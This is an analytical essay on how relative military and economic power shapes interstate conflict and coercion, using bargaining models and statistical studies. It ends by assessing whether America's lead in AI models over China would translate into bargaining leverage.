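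It is hard to see what evidence would count against this part of the theory, because it predicts a mix of successes and failures for selection cases, and almost any record would be a mix. Researchers also know how a crisis ended when they judge how strong a signal was. A simpler pattern in the same ten cases gives Kroenig some support. The side with the larger arsenal had all three successes, and the Soviet Union failed twice over Berlin when it was far behind. But the June 1969 threat failed despite a larger arsenal, so having one at most made success possible.

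Known nuclear superiority could still bring concessions before any crisis begins, and the ten cases would not include them. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened. They argue that a target would expect a nuclear threat only over something important, and that such a large concession would be easy to see. The target would also do better to wait, they say, because the threat might never come, and if it did, the target could still concede. This reasoning covers concessions made to avoid an explicit nuclear threat, but it is less convincing for ordinary disputes in which a government gives way early because any fighting with a nuclear power could escalate.

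Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *General Nuclear Compellence* (2019) that a state can win concessions by acquiring nuclear weapons, without making a threat. Three of their four examples involve concessions from allies. In the fourth, the United States recognized the People's Republic of China and downgraded relations with Taiwan after China acquired the bomb, but Washington also wanted to isolate the Soviet Union.

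## Who starts disputes and wars

Studies of wars, crises and threats cover only cases in which some government has already chosen to start a conflict. To find out whether strength affects that choice, researchers compare states that fought to the much larger number that didn't. Most of these researchers are trying to settle an old argument about whether two states are more likely to fight when they are equally strong or when one is much stronger.

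### Why equality might keep the peace or break it

Balance-of-power theorists such as Hans Morgenthau expect peace when rival states are about equally strong. They argue that both sides moderate their demands if neither can count on winning, whereas nobody can restrain a dominant state. A. F. K. Organski, who founded power-transition theory, expected peace when one state is much stronger, because it can get what it wants without fighting and a weak state would be foolish to resist. In his theory, war becomes likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the dominant state.

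The two theories lead to opposite policies. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a government that believes in the balance of power should try to stay level with its rivals. One that believes Organski should want the leading state to keep its advantage and offer rising states concessions in proportion to their growth.

Powell (1996) argues in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that each school describes one of two opposing effects. As one side grows stronger, its opponent becomes more willing to accept any given demand, as Organski stressed, but the stronger side also demands more, as balance-of-power theorists stressed. The two effects can cancel out in a model with a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, like the one used earlier for compellent threats.

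Powell changes this result by adding an existing division of the prize, which a state can keep by turning down an offer. Suppose A already holds a share q of a prize worth 1 and would win a war with probability p > q. Each side's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only that side knows it.

1. B has no reason to attack, because war would on average leave it with less than it already holds.
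2. If B offers A a share x, A attacks when p minus its cost of war is greater than x. The chance of an attack is therefore p − x.
3. A larger offer lowers the risk of war but leaves B with less. B does best by accepting a risk of (1 − cB)/2, where cB is its own cost of war.
4. The risk can't exceed p − q, because A already has q. If B would be willing to run a greater risk than that, it simply offers nothing new.
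5. Averaging over all of B's possible costs gives a chance of war of g − g², where g is the gap between p and q. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the chance stays at 25%.

The table shows the chance of war for different values of p and q.

| A's odds of victory | A holds 30% | A holds 50% | A holds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 24% | 0% |

In Powell's model, the danger of war comes from a mismatch between what a state has and what it could expect to gain by fighting. If two states each hold half the prize, war is least likely when they are equally powerful, as balance-of-power theorists expect. If one holds 90%, parity is dangerous and that state's preponderance is safe, as Organski expected.

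The 25% ceiling comes from the assumed range of costs, but the finding that war is least likely when power matches benefits holds for any beliefs about the other side's costs, as long as neither state enjoys taking risks. However, the model has only two states, so it leaves out the possibility that several states will combine against an aggressor. It also holds the odds of victory fixed, whereas Organski worried about changes in those odds.

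### Which pairs fight, and which side begins

The early statistical tests contradicted one another. In Powell's summary, Siverson and Tennefoss found parity more peaceful, while Kim and Moul found preponderance more peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found parity safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relation, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes.

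Powell suggests that these results may conflict because researchers generally didn't control for the distribution of benefits. The table above implies that a sample in which most states held equal shares of the benefits would support balance-of-power theory, while one in which the strong already held most of them would support Organski. The studies also examined different outcomes, including the outbreak of great-power wars and the escalation of existing disputes, so benefits may not be the whole explanation.

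Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) followed pairs of states year by year from 1816 to 1965, roughly 200,000 observations in all, to find the conditions under which wars began. Sharing a border mattered most. War was less likely when one side was overwhelmingly stronger, defined as having at least ten times the other's CINC score (a capability ratio of about 0.91). This supports Organski's view that preponderance favors peace, but the effect was much weaker than that of sharing a border.

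In *The Balance of Power and War*, the answer changes with the design of the test. The paper uses data on militarized confrontations from 1816 to 2014 and controls for distance, borders, major-power status and years of peace. When each pair appears twice, once with each state as the possible initiator, the state with the higher CINC score is more likely to start a confrontation. When each pair appears only once, pairs with more unequal scores are less likely to have a confrontation. The paper treats the first result as support for balance-of-power theory and the second as support for power-transition theory, but does not explain the contradiction.

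The two results can both be true because they answer different questions. The table gives an invented example.

| Disputes per 1,000 years | Even pairs | Lopsided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Started by the stronger side | 5 | 6 |
| Started by the weaker side | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Here strength makes a state more likely to start a dispute, but unequal pairs still have fewer disputes because weakness lowers a state's chance of starting one by more than strength raises it. A regression on possible initiators can miss this difference if, like this one, it assumes that an advantage raises the log-odds of starting a confrontation by as much as an equal disadvantage lowers them.

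The effect of strength is also small, too small to help much in forecasting a conflict. The coefficient on the logarithm of the power ratio is 0.084, so a state with ten times its opponent's CINC score has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than one at parity. If a state at parity had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a confrontation in a given year, a tenfold advantage would raise it to about 1.2 in 1,000. In the same model, being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23, and having a major power in the pair multiplies them by 3.

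### Strong states with few benefits

Testing Powell's theory requires a measure of what each state already has, and in 1996 Powell could not find an adequate one. He showed that, for states that neither seek nor avoid risk, the measure used by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman amounted to assuming that the existing division was always even. Researchers can't use such a measure to test whether a mismatch between a state's power and its share leads to war, because it doesn't distinguish strong states that are satisfied with their share from those that are not.

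In *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), William Reed, David Clark, Timothy Nordstrom and Wonjae Hwang tried to test whether the effect of relative power on conflict depends on the distribution of benefits, and concluded that it does. For example, two equally strong states should be more likely to fight if their benefits are very unequal than if they are equal.

Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their DOE scores and found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits was preponderant. Reed and colleagues had not found this consistent pattern. The pattern is close to Powell's prediction and goes against both older schools, since neither equal pairs nor lopsided pairs in general are the most dangerous.

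This result is some of the best evidence that the capability ratio has hidden an effect of power on conflict. Both analyses depend on how well researchers can measure benefits, which include things as different as territory, trade and influence over international rules. Very strong states with very few benefits are probably rare, because states tend to gain benefits as they grow. If so, the estimate of the risk they pose relies more on the shape of the statistical model than on observed cases. We also can't infer how much more dangerous the worst combination is than the others just from knowing which one it is.

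### Who issues threats

Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, finds that a state is more likely to issue a threat when it has greater relative military power, as measured by MMP, his index based on weapons. When he compares models of threats that use different indices, MMP does well, though here too a better fit need not mean a better measure of power.

Sechser's data on compellent threats show a similar pattern, with the challenger spending more on its military than the target did in 78% of cases. The figure would be close to 50% if the higher and lower spender in each pair were equally likely to make threats. Some of the difference must arise because great powers have interests in more places and so have more quarrels.

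Measures based on weapons have a further problem, because a government that plans to coerce its neighbours may build up its forces first, as Germany did in the 1930s. Military strength would then predict threats partly because governments that intended to make them had armed first. The same problem affects tests of parity, since a state that fears its neighbour has good reason to catch up with it.

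### Gibler's challenge

Douglas Gibler argued in 2017 that the apparent link between parity and conflict comes mostly from how states formed. Relative capabilities change slowly. In his data, the distribution of capabilities in the first year of a pair's existence predicts the later distribution almost 80% of the time. Most of the variation in parity is therefore between pairs of states, and researchers who compare equal pairs with unequal ones are also comparing different regions and histories.

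States that become independent together are more likely to be neighbours than other pairs. After 1816, about 14% of pairs that entered the international system in the same year shared a land border, compared with 1.4% of other pairs. Neighbours that formed at the same time also tend to be closer in strength. On average, the stronger state had 75% of such a pair's combined capabilities, compared with 86% for states that formed at different times and didn't share a border. New neighbours may have unsettled frontiers to fight over. The breakup of an empire can therefore produce both parity and conflict without one causing the other.

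Gibler tested this on about 650,000 observations of pairs of states. In one set of models, he measured parity as the weaker state's capabilities divided by the stronger state's. The table shows how his estimates change as he adds controls. I converted his coefficients into the change in the odds of a militarized dispute when a pair goes from complete inequality to exact equality.

| What the model includes | Change in the odds of a dispute | Statistically significant? |
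|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | +16% | No |
| Parity when the pair formed | +49% | Yes |
| Parity when the pair formed, and rivalry | +10% | No |

The middle row is the most favourable to Organski. Once the model accounts for how equal two states were at the start, pairs that have since become more equal have more disputes. But the effect mostly disappears when Gibler adds rivalry to the model, which multiplies the odds of a dispute by more than seven. He concludes that hostility causes the move towards parity, because rivals arm against each other. Adjusting capabilities for the distance between the states gives much the same pattern.

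This conclusion depends on treating rivalry as a cause of parity rather than an effect. If two states became rivals because one was catching up with the other, controlling for rivalry would remove part of the effect that Organski was trying to explain. Some lists also identify rivals by their history of repeated disputes, so rivalry is almost certain to predict more disputes. Gibler's evidence on how states formed avoids this problem and is harder to rebut. It is a good reason to doubt any estimate based only on comparing equal pairs of states with unequal ones.

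Organski's supporters could also argue that parity is dangerous only when the rising state is dissatisfied. Gibler used a common measure of satisfaction, which compares a state's alliances with those of the leading power (Britain until 1945 and the United States afterwards). By itself, this measure significantly predicted disputes in only one of six models. That result is weak evidence against the theory, because alliances are a poor guide to whether a state is content with its share of territory or trade.

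### Why a declining state might attack

Organski's rising challenger has a reason to wait. If it will be stronger in ten years, it can get better terms or fight with better odds then. The declining state has more reason to fight now. Fearon described this as a commitment problem, which can lead to war even if both sides agree about the odds. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* treats it separately from informational problems.

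Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. The declining state has a 90% chance of winning now but would have only a 40% chance later, and each side loses 10 if they fight. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to the declining state. To avoid war, the rising state could offer it the entire first-period prize of 100. In the second period, the rising state would concede no more than 50, since it could get 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 150 to the declining state, so it attacks.

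Both states would be better off if the rising state could promise to hand over 75 in the second period, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. It also cannot make up the difference in advance, because it has only 100 to give today. The table shows variations of this example.

| Declining state's odds now | Odds later | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most it can get in peace | Result |
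|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | 150 | 180 | Deal possible |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 170 | 150 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 25 | 155 | 165 | Deal possible |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 110 | 120 | Deal possible |

A deal is possible if the shift in power is small or if war would be costly. The fall is 0.5 in both the second and last rows, but in the last row the declining state starts out weaker, so the rising state can offer it enough to prevent a war. The most dangerous case is a strong state that expects a large and rapid decline. The current year's capability ratio can't distinguish that state from one that expects to stay strong.

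In a standard example, several German leaders before 1914 feared that Russia's army reforms and new railways would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, and some preferred an early war to a later one. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered in the July crisis, when Germany also had to consider its alliance with Austria.

### Measuring a shift that hasn't happened

The commitment problem depends on how governments expect capabilities to change, but the data show only how they did change. The simplest approach is to measure how far the capability ratio between two states has already moved. In Gibler's data, when the stronger state's share of the pair's capabilities is 0.1 lower than when the pair formed, the odds of a dispute are about 13% higher. After he controls for rivalry, the increase falls to about 4% and is no longer statistically significant. This is a poor test of the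 commitment problem, because a declining state has no further reason to hurry once the shift has finished.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated future shifts in relative power to get closer to what governments expected. They found that pairs of states facing larger shifts were more likely to fight, which supports the theory more directly than evidence about past changes does. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The estimate will tend to be too small if the forecasts differ randomly from what leaders believed at the time. It will be too large if hostility leads states both to arm and to fight, as Gibler suspects.

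Forecasts based on capabilities also work best for gradual changes, such as those in population and industry. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. The rising state can choose whether to make such an investment, and it does better not to if its rival would see the programme and attack before it was finished. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect peace when military investments are fully visible and the threat of attack is credible.

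The danger of war comes when a state might be able to arm in secret. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is building a weapon, and inspectors would detect a real programme half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If the government would lose 100 units in future concessions to a rival with the weapon, its expected loss from waiting is about 18. It would attack if it expected to lose 10 in a war that was sure to stop the programme, even though there would be about an 82% chance that no programme existed. If it expected to lose 30 in the war, it would wait.

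Debs and Monteiro argue that a state that can fight a preventive war with small losses is more likely to attack a rival that isn't arming. They apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was far stronger than Iraq and suspected it of pursuing weapons that would have made it harder to coerce. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of those weapons. The United States also had other motives, including the wish to remove Saddam Hussein, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

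If Debs and Monteiro are right, the shifts in power that matter most will often be missing from the data. A state that is deterred from arming produces neither a shift nor a war. A successful preventive attack stops the shift before it appears in the capability figures, and an attack on a state that was never arming has no real shift behind it. In 2003, a forecast based on steel output, population and military spending would have shown little reason for the United States to fear a shift in power toward Iraq.

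## From an AI lead to bargaining leverage

A forecast of power based on steel, population and military spending would also miss most of a lead in artificial intelligence. For such a lead to improve a state's terms in a dispute, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The state has better AI systems than its rival, or more of them.
2. It turns them into a stronger economy or stronger armed forces.
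3. That strength raises its odds of victory or lowers its costs of fighting.
4. The rival concedes something as a result.

Evaluators regularly compare American and Chinese models, so the evidence on which country has better systems is fairly good. There is much less evidence on what those systems add to an economy or an army. We can judge whether a lead wins concessions only from bargaining theory and the historical studies, and none of the wars, crises or threats in those studies depended on an AI lead.

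### How far ahead the United States is

The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that GLM-5.2, which China's Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December and matched one from February on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute for leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions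 are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might reach nine months, and cited an Epoch AI estimate for two recent models.

| Measure | Date | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber | July 2026 | about 4 months |
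| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI on GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, via Tom's Hardware | autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, possible lag | November 2026 | up to 9 months |

These estimates agree fairly well on the size of the gap but not on whether it is growing or shrinking. The British institute thought the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, while CAISI thought it was widening. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady.

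Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag in months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. Suppose American models scored 106 in April and 112 in July, and a Chinese model scores 108 in August. The Chinese model is four months behind if we compare it with the April model and one month behind if we use the July model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 108 in May, which makes the lag three months.

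Percentages are even harder to interpret. MeriTalk reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave a gap of about 3% in October. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the Stanford figure to Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Arena rated the American model at 1,503 points and the Chinese one at 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. Under the standard formula, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In November, Artificial Analysis scored the leading American model at 65 and the leading Chinese one at 47, a gap that looks far larger. But it had recently changed its tests, so those scores can't show how the gap has changed over time.

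### Computing power

The American advantage in chips is much larger than a seven-month lead would suggest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of 16 to one. The ratios may differ partly because American companies own chips in other countries, which count as American by owner but not by location.

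Neither ratio is precise. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures, though it estimates elsewhere that they made up roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2025. If the 16-to-one ratio also omits them, including them would lower it to about 11 to one. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other Asian countries, which a count by location or ownership would miss.

China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. In that case, Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, or about 100 times as much in total.

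Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, may explain why so large an advantage in chips produces so short a lead in models. Heffernan relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a 16-to-one advantage in chips should give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover about half of that through distillation. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling aggressively. China's embassy has called similar accusations against Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, unfounded. If the estimate is right, American labs could lengthen their lead considerably by making their models harder to copy, even without improving them. But the estimate is second-hand, and it depends on a guess about how much Chinese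 labs would have achieved alone.

### From better models to fielded capability

A lead in months doesn't measure how much more the better model can do. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, that gap varies widely from test to test. The right-hand column gives the best American score on each test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98% | 99% |
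| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another computer language (PortBench) | 42% | 80% |
| Building attacks from known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21% | 57% |

The two are nearly level on exams, but the American models are far ahead on longer practical tasks. The last row is the most relevant to a military. The best American model scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on this test, even though GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in cyber capability. When progress is fast, models a few months apart can differ greatly in capability.

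A joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), similarly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well below the newest American models. This is official evidence about a skill that armed forces want. But ExploitBench gives the model a flawed program and the patch that fixes it. Someone attacking a defended military network would also have to find the flaw, get in and stay hidden, against defenders who may be using AI themselves.

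There is less evidence on AI's economic effects. The Decoder notes that businesses have no reliable way to measure what they gain from AI, partly because they also have to train staff and check for errors. Revenue roughly indicates use. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But many Chinese models are free to download, so revenue probably understates their use.

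China may also be better at putting AI to work than its models suggest. Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers and firms care more about efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world than about building the most advanced system. China also leads in installing industrial robots. The AI governance researcher Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans exaggerate such advantages by mistaking China's official ambitions for achievements. Both could be right, since Chan was describing China's priorities rather than its results.

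Chips matter again at this stage, because a state needs them to run models as well as to train them. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, it could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model. A state could therefore catch up completely in model quality and still be far behind in how many copies it can run. However, five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so a government that wanted it for a war would have to buy it or take it over.

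AI models spread much faster than earlier weapons did. Rivals took three or four years to copy HMS Dreadnought and the atomic bomb, whereas China has usually matched American models in well under a year. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, other states can run it, and CAISI warns that they can get round its safeguards. Weapons that use AI should spread more slowly, because an army also needs sensors, communications and trained soldiers. Beckley made a similar argument about modern forces in 2010. A state that is slightly behind in models could therefore be further behind in the field, though its lag there could also be shorter if it adopts AI faster than its rival.

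### One lead on several indices

Even if an AI lead did strengthen a state, different indices would measure that lead very differently. Suppose two states are equal until AI raises one state's GDP, energy use and military spending by 50%, leaving everything else unchanged. The scores for this example follow from the indices' formulas and are not published results.

| Index | Leader's ratio before | Leader's ratio after |
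|---|---|---|
| Net resources | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GDP | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Military spending | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| CINC, with only these two states | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| MMP | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Because net resources depend on the square of GDP, the leader's score rises to 2.25 (1.5²) times its rival's, which gives a ratio of 0.69 (2.25/3.25). On CINC, the leader has 60% of the energy use and military spending and 50% of the other four components, so its average across all six is 0.53. MMP counts weapons, so the leader's ratio stays at 0.50 until it buys more. If it then acquired 50% more of every kind, its ratio would be 0.60. Software that made its existing weapons more accurate would probably not change the ratio.

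The lead might not even show up in CINC. Suppose the leader also uses AI to halve the number of soldiers it needs. Its share of military personnel falls to a third and its overall ratio to 0.51, although it may be no weaker than before. CINC also counts energy the same whether it powers a steel mill or a data centre. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese industry uses nearly two-thirds of that.

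Net resources has the opposite weakness, because it magnifies any error in GDP. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's GDP rose 89% overnight in 2014 when its statisticians revised their method. Under Beckley's formula, that revision would have multiplied Nigeria's net resources by about 3.6. A change in how statisticians value software or data centres could similarly raise a country's measured power without changing anything a rival would notice.

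The choice of index matters for forecasts of who wins a war. In Reiter and Stam's model, a ratio of 0.53 raises the chance of winning an otherwise even war from 50% to 55%. A ratio of 0.69 would raise it to 76%, but this figure is only an illustration, because they estimated the effect for scores like CINC's, not for net resources.

A 50% advantage is also far more than today's AI lead implies. Suppose AI adds the same amount to annual growth in both countries, but reaches one of them seven months later. The table shows the leader's advantage, assuming that energy use and military spending grow at the same rate as GDP.

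| Extra growth from AI per year | Leader's GDP advantage | Net resources ratio | CINC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.53 |

A seven-month lead would produce a 50% advantage only if AI doubled the size of both economies every year. At growth rates closer to those of modern economies, the lead would hardly show on any index. It could matter more if the leader also adopted AI more widely or ran many more copies, or if AI helped its armed forces without affecting GDP much.

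### Better odds or lower costs

Fielding AI is not enough to give a state leverage, because the value of a military advantage depends on whether it helps with attack or defence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says that the war in Ukraine arguably shows technology favouring defenders, but that future AI-enabled weapons could shift the balance towards attackers. Both claims are tentative, and the war involves much besides AI.

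The distinction between attack and defense matters because a state that wants something new has to threaten to attack. Suppose two states each hold half of a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. AI raises one state's chance of winning from 60% to 80% when it defends, but only from 40% to 45% when it attacks. An attack is worth 45 − 10 = 35 to that state, less than the 50 it already holds, so it can't credibly threaten one. AI has made the state much safer but given it no more leverage. If AI instead raised its chance of winning an attack to 80%, the attack would be worth 70, and its rival should concede at least 20.

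AI could also reduce a state's losses from fighting, for example by replacing pilots and soldiers with machines. In the bargaining model, this lets the state demand more, but its rival may also refuse more often, as with the compellent threats discussed earlier. If the rival replaces its soldiers too, both sides lose less by fighting, and the range of settlements they both prefer to war narrows. A smaller disagreement about who would win could then be enough to start a war.

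### Why a large lead might be different

The argument that a large AI lead would bring concessions starts from the claim that AI could change what power consists of. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI could automate labour, become the source of a country's economic competitiveness and let a state dominate its rivals militarily. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI labs, expects transformative AI by 2028 and therefore wants the United States to defend its advantage in computing power. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, though he says this is to give them time to develop AI more slowly and safely.

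None of this establishes that past failures of strong states are irrelevant, and the enormous capability gaps already in the historical record are a problem for that inference. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the American side in Vietnam was about 53 times as powerful as its opponent, and by CINC, the United States had nearly 35 times Afghanistan's capabilities in 2001. A seven-month lead in models seems modest by comparison. An AI lead would fall outside the historical range only if it could do something that larger armies and better weapons couldn't do.

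An AI lead might, for instance, make occupation easier. Strong states have often beaten an army and then failed to control the population, and Sullivan argues that they failed because they needed people to comply. If machines could patrol streets and find insurgents with few soldiers and little harm to civilians, a strong state could hold what it took, and its threats to invade would be more believable. In Iraq, however, American soldiers in mechanized forces had less contact with the population and seem to have understood it less well. Machines might gather more information through surveillance, or relying on them might repeat this problem on a larger scale.

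The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 is a closer comparison to an AI lead than Vietnam or Afghanistan, because the United States had a type of weapon its rivals lacked as well as greater overall capabilities. The monopoly may have helped bring about Japan's surrender, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or taking control of Eastern Europe. Supporters of the argument could fairly answer that the United States had few bombs and did not want another war. But that would mean a state's willingness to use a decisive weapon can be in doubt even when no other state has one.

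Bargaining theory supports the argument more than these cases do. In the model of compellent threats, a challenger that is nearly certain to win already demands the whole prize. If it grows stronger, it cannot demand more, so its threats succeed more often. An AI lead that large should therefore bring concessions unless the leader keeps adding demands. The record provides little evidence on this because it has few cases in which a determined challenger was nearly certain to win.

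The lead might also grow quickly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research. If both sides progressed twice as fast, a seven-month lead would be worth as much as a 14-month lead is now. But Chinese labs could also use AI to catch up, and distilling better American models has helped them before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten sabotage against any state that tries to use AI to dominate them, so the leader might never get to exploit its advantage.

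### What would still limit concessions

Kitchen gives a general reason not to infer concessions from a lead of any kind. He calls it a fallacy to confuse power with the resources that produce it, because what a resource can do depends on the dispute. A state can rarely convert one kind of advantage into another, and a weaker opponent can make the dispute more damaging to the stronger state or refuse to give in. He is writing about national power in general, but his argument clearly applies to a lead in AI models, whose uses also depend on the dispute.

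This argument doesn't make every comparison of strength worthless, since the side with the higher CINC score won 70% of the bilateral wars Beckley studied. Kitchen's warning applies better to a government that looks at a ranking of AI models and expects its rival to give way over, say, a disputed island.

The rest of the case relies on older research on threats, and nobody has tested whether it applies to an AI lead. The first obstacle is resolve. A rival that thinks its survival is at stake may accept losses that the leader would not, and a better model does not change how much each side cares. AI might help the leader estimate how much its rival cares, but governments have good reason to hide this, and some may not know until a war begins.

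#### Secrecy about capability

A lead can't improve a state's terms unless its rival believes in it, and governments may find AI leads hard to judge. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, July 2026) reported that China's Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in front-end coding tests. The model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index that month but ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. It had never ranked near the top in the official cyber tests. Over those two months, a Chinese official could have found credible evidence for very different views of how the two countries compared.

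Military uses are harder to observe, and showing them to a rival may destroy their value. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. The rival thinks the odds are even, so it will concede at most 60. But the leader has a secret way into the rival's command networks and would win 75% of the time, so it won't accept less than 65. The two can't agree and may fight.

If the leader reveals what it can do, there are two possibilities:

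- The rival can't fix the weakness. The odds remain at 75%, and the leader can expect between 65 and 85.
- The rival fixes it, and the odds fall to 55%. The leader can now expect only between 45 and 65.

The leading state will therefore want to demonstrate advantages that are hard to counter, such as a large fleet of drones, and hide those that a rival could counter with a software update. Hidden advantages may still win a war, but they bring little leverage before it. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and AI could make it worse if more of a state's strength lies in software.

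#### Assurances and delay

A rival also has to believe the assurance that a concession will end the demands. An AI lead could make that harder to believe, because a state that expects to be much stronger next year may make further demands. It could promise to limit its military use of AI, but inspectors would have trouble checking what software a data centre is running. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, though, military superiority increased belief in the threat about twice as much as it reduced belief in the assurance, so doubts about assurances probably reduce leverage without cancelling it.

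But if the rival expects to catch up, it has a reason to stall. Suppose the leader would win 70% of the time now but only 50% once the rival has matched its systems. With the same costs as before, the most the rival would concede falls from 80 to 60, so it can get a better deal by prolonging the talks until it catches up. In 1969, about seven months passed between the Chinese ambush on the Soviet border and China's agreement to hold talks, roughly equal to China's average lag in AI. A leader can set a deadline, but it then has to be willing to fight if the deadline passes without a deal.

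It isn't clear how long a lead would have to be to avoid this problem. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be and got no clear answer. They were discussing when the United States could safely slow down, but a government planning to use its lead in negotiations would also need an answer.

#### Nuclear arsenals

The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an AI lead gives little leverage over vital interests unless it changes that. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a state that would lose 990 in a nuclear war over a prize worth 10 would accept only about a 1% risk of war, hardly more than its rival would accept. Better AI models don't change those figures by themselves.

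They would change if AI helped the leader find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or shoot down most of what the rival launched. If that reduced the leader's expected loss by 80%, to 198, the leader could accept a risk of about 5% and would have a considerable advantage in a crisis. Higgins's finding that survivable forces matter more than the number of warheads fits this reasoning. But the rival could respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them at the first warning of an attack. The leader also could not be sure its defences would work until it needed them.
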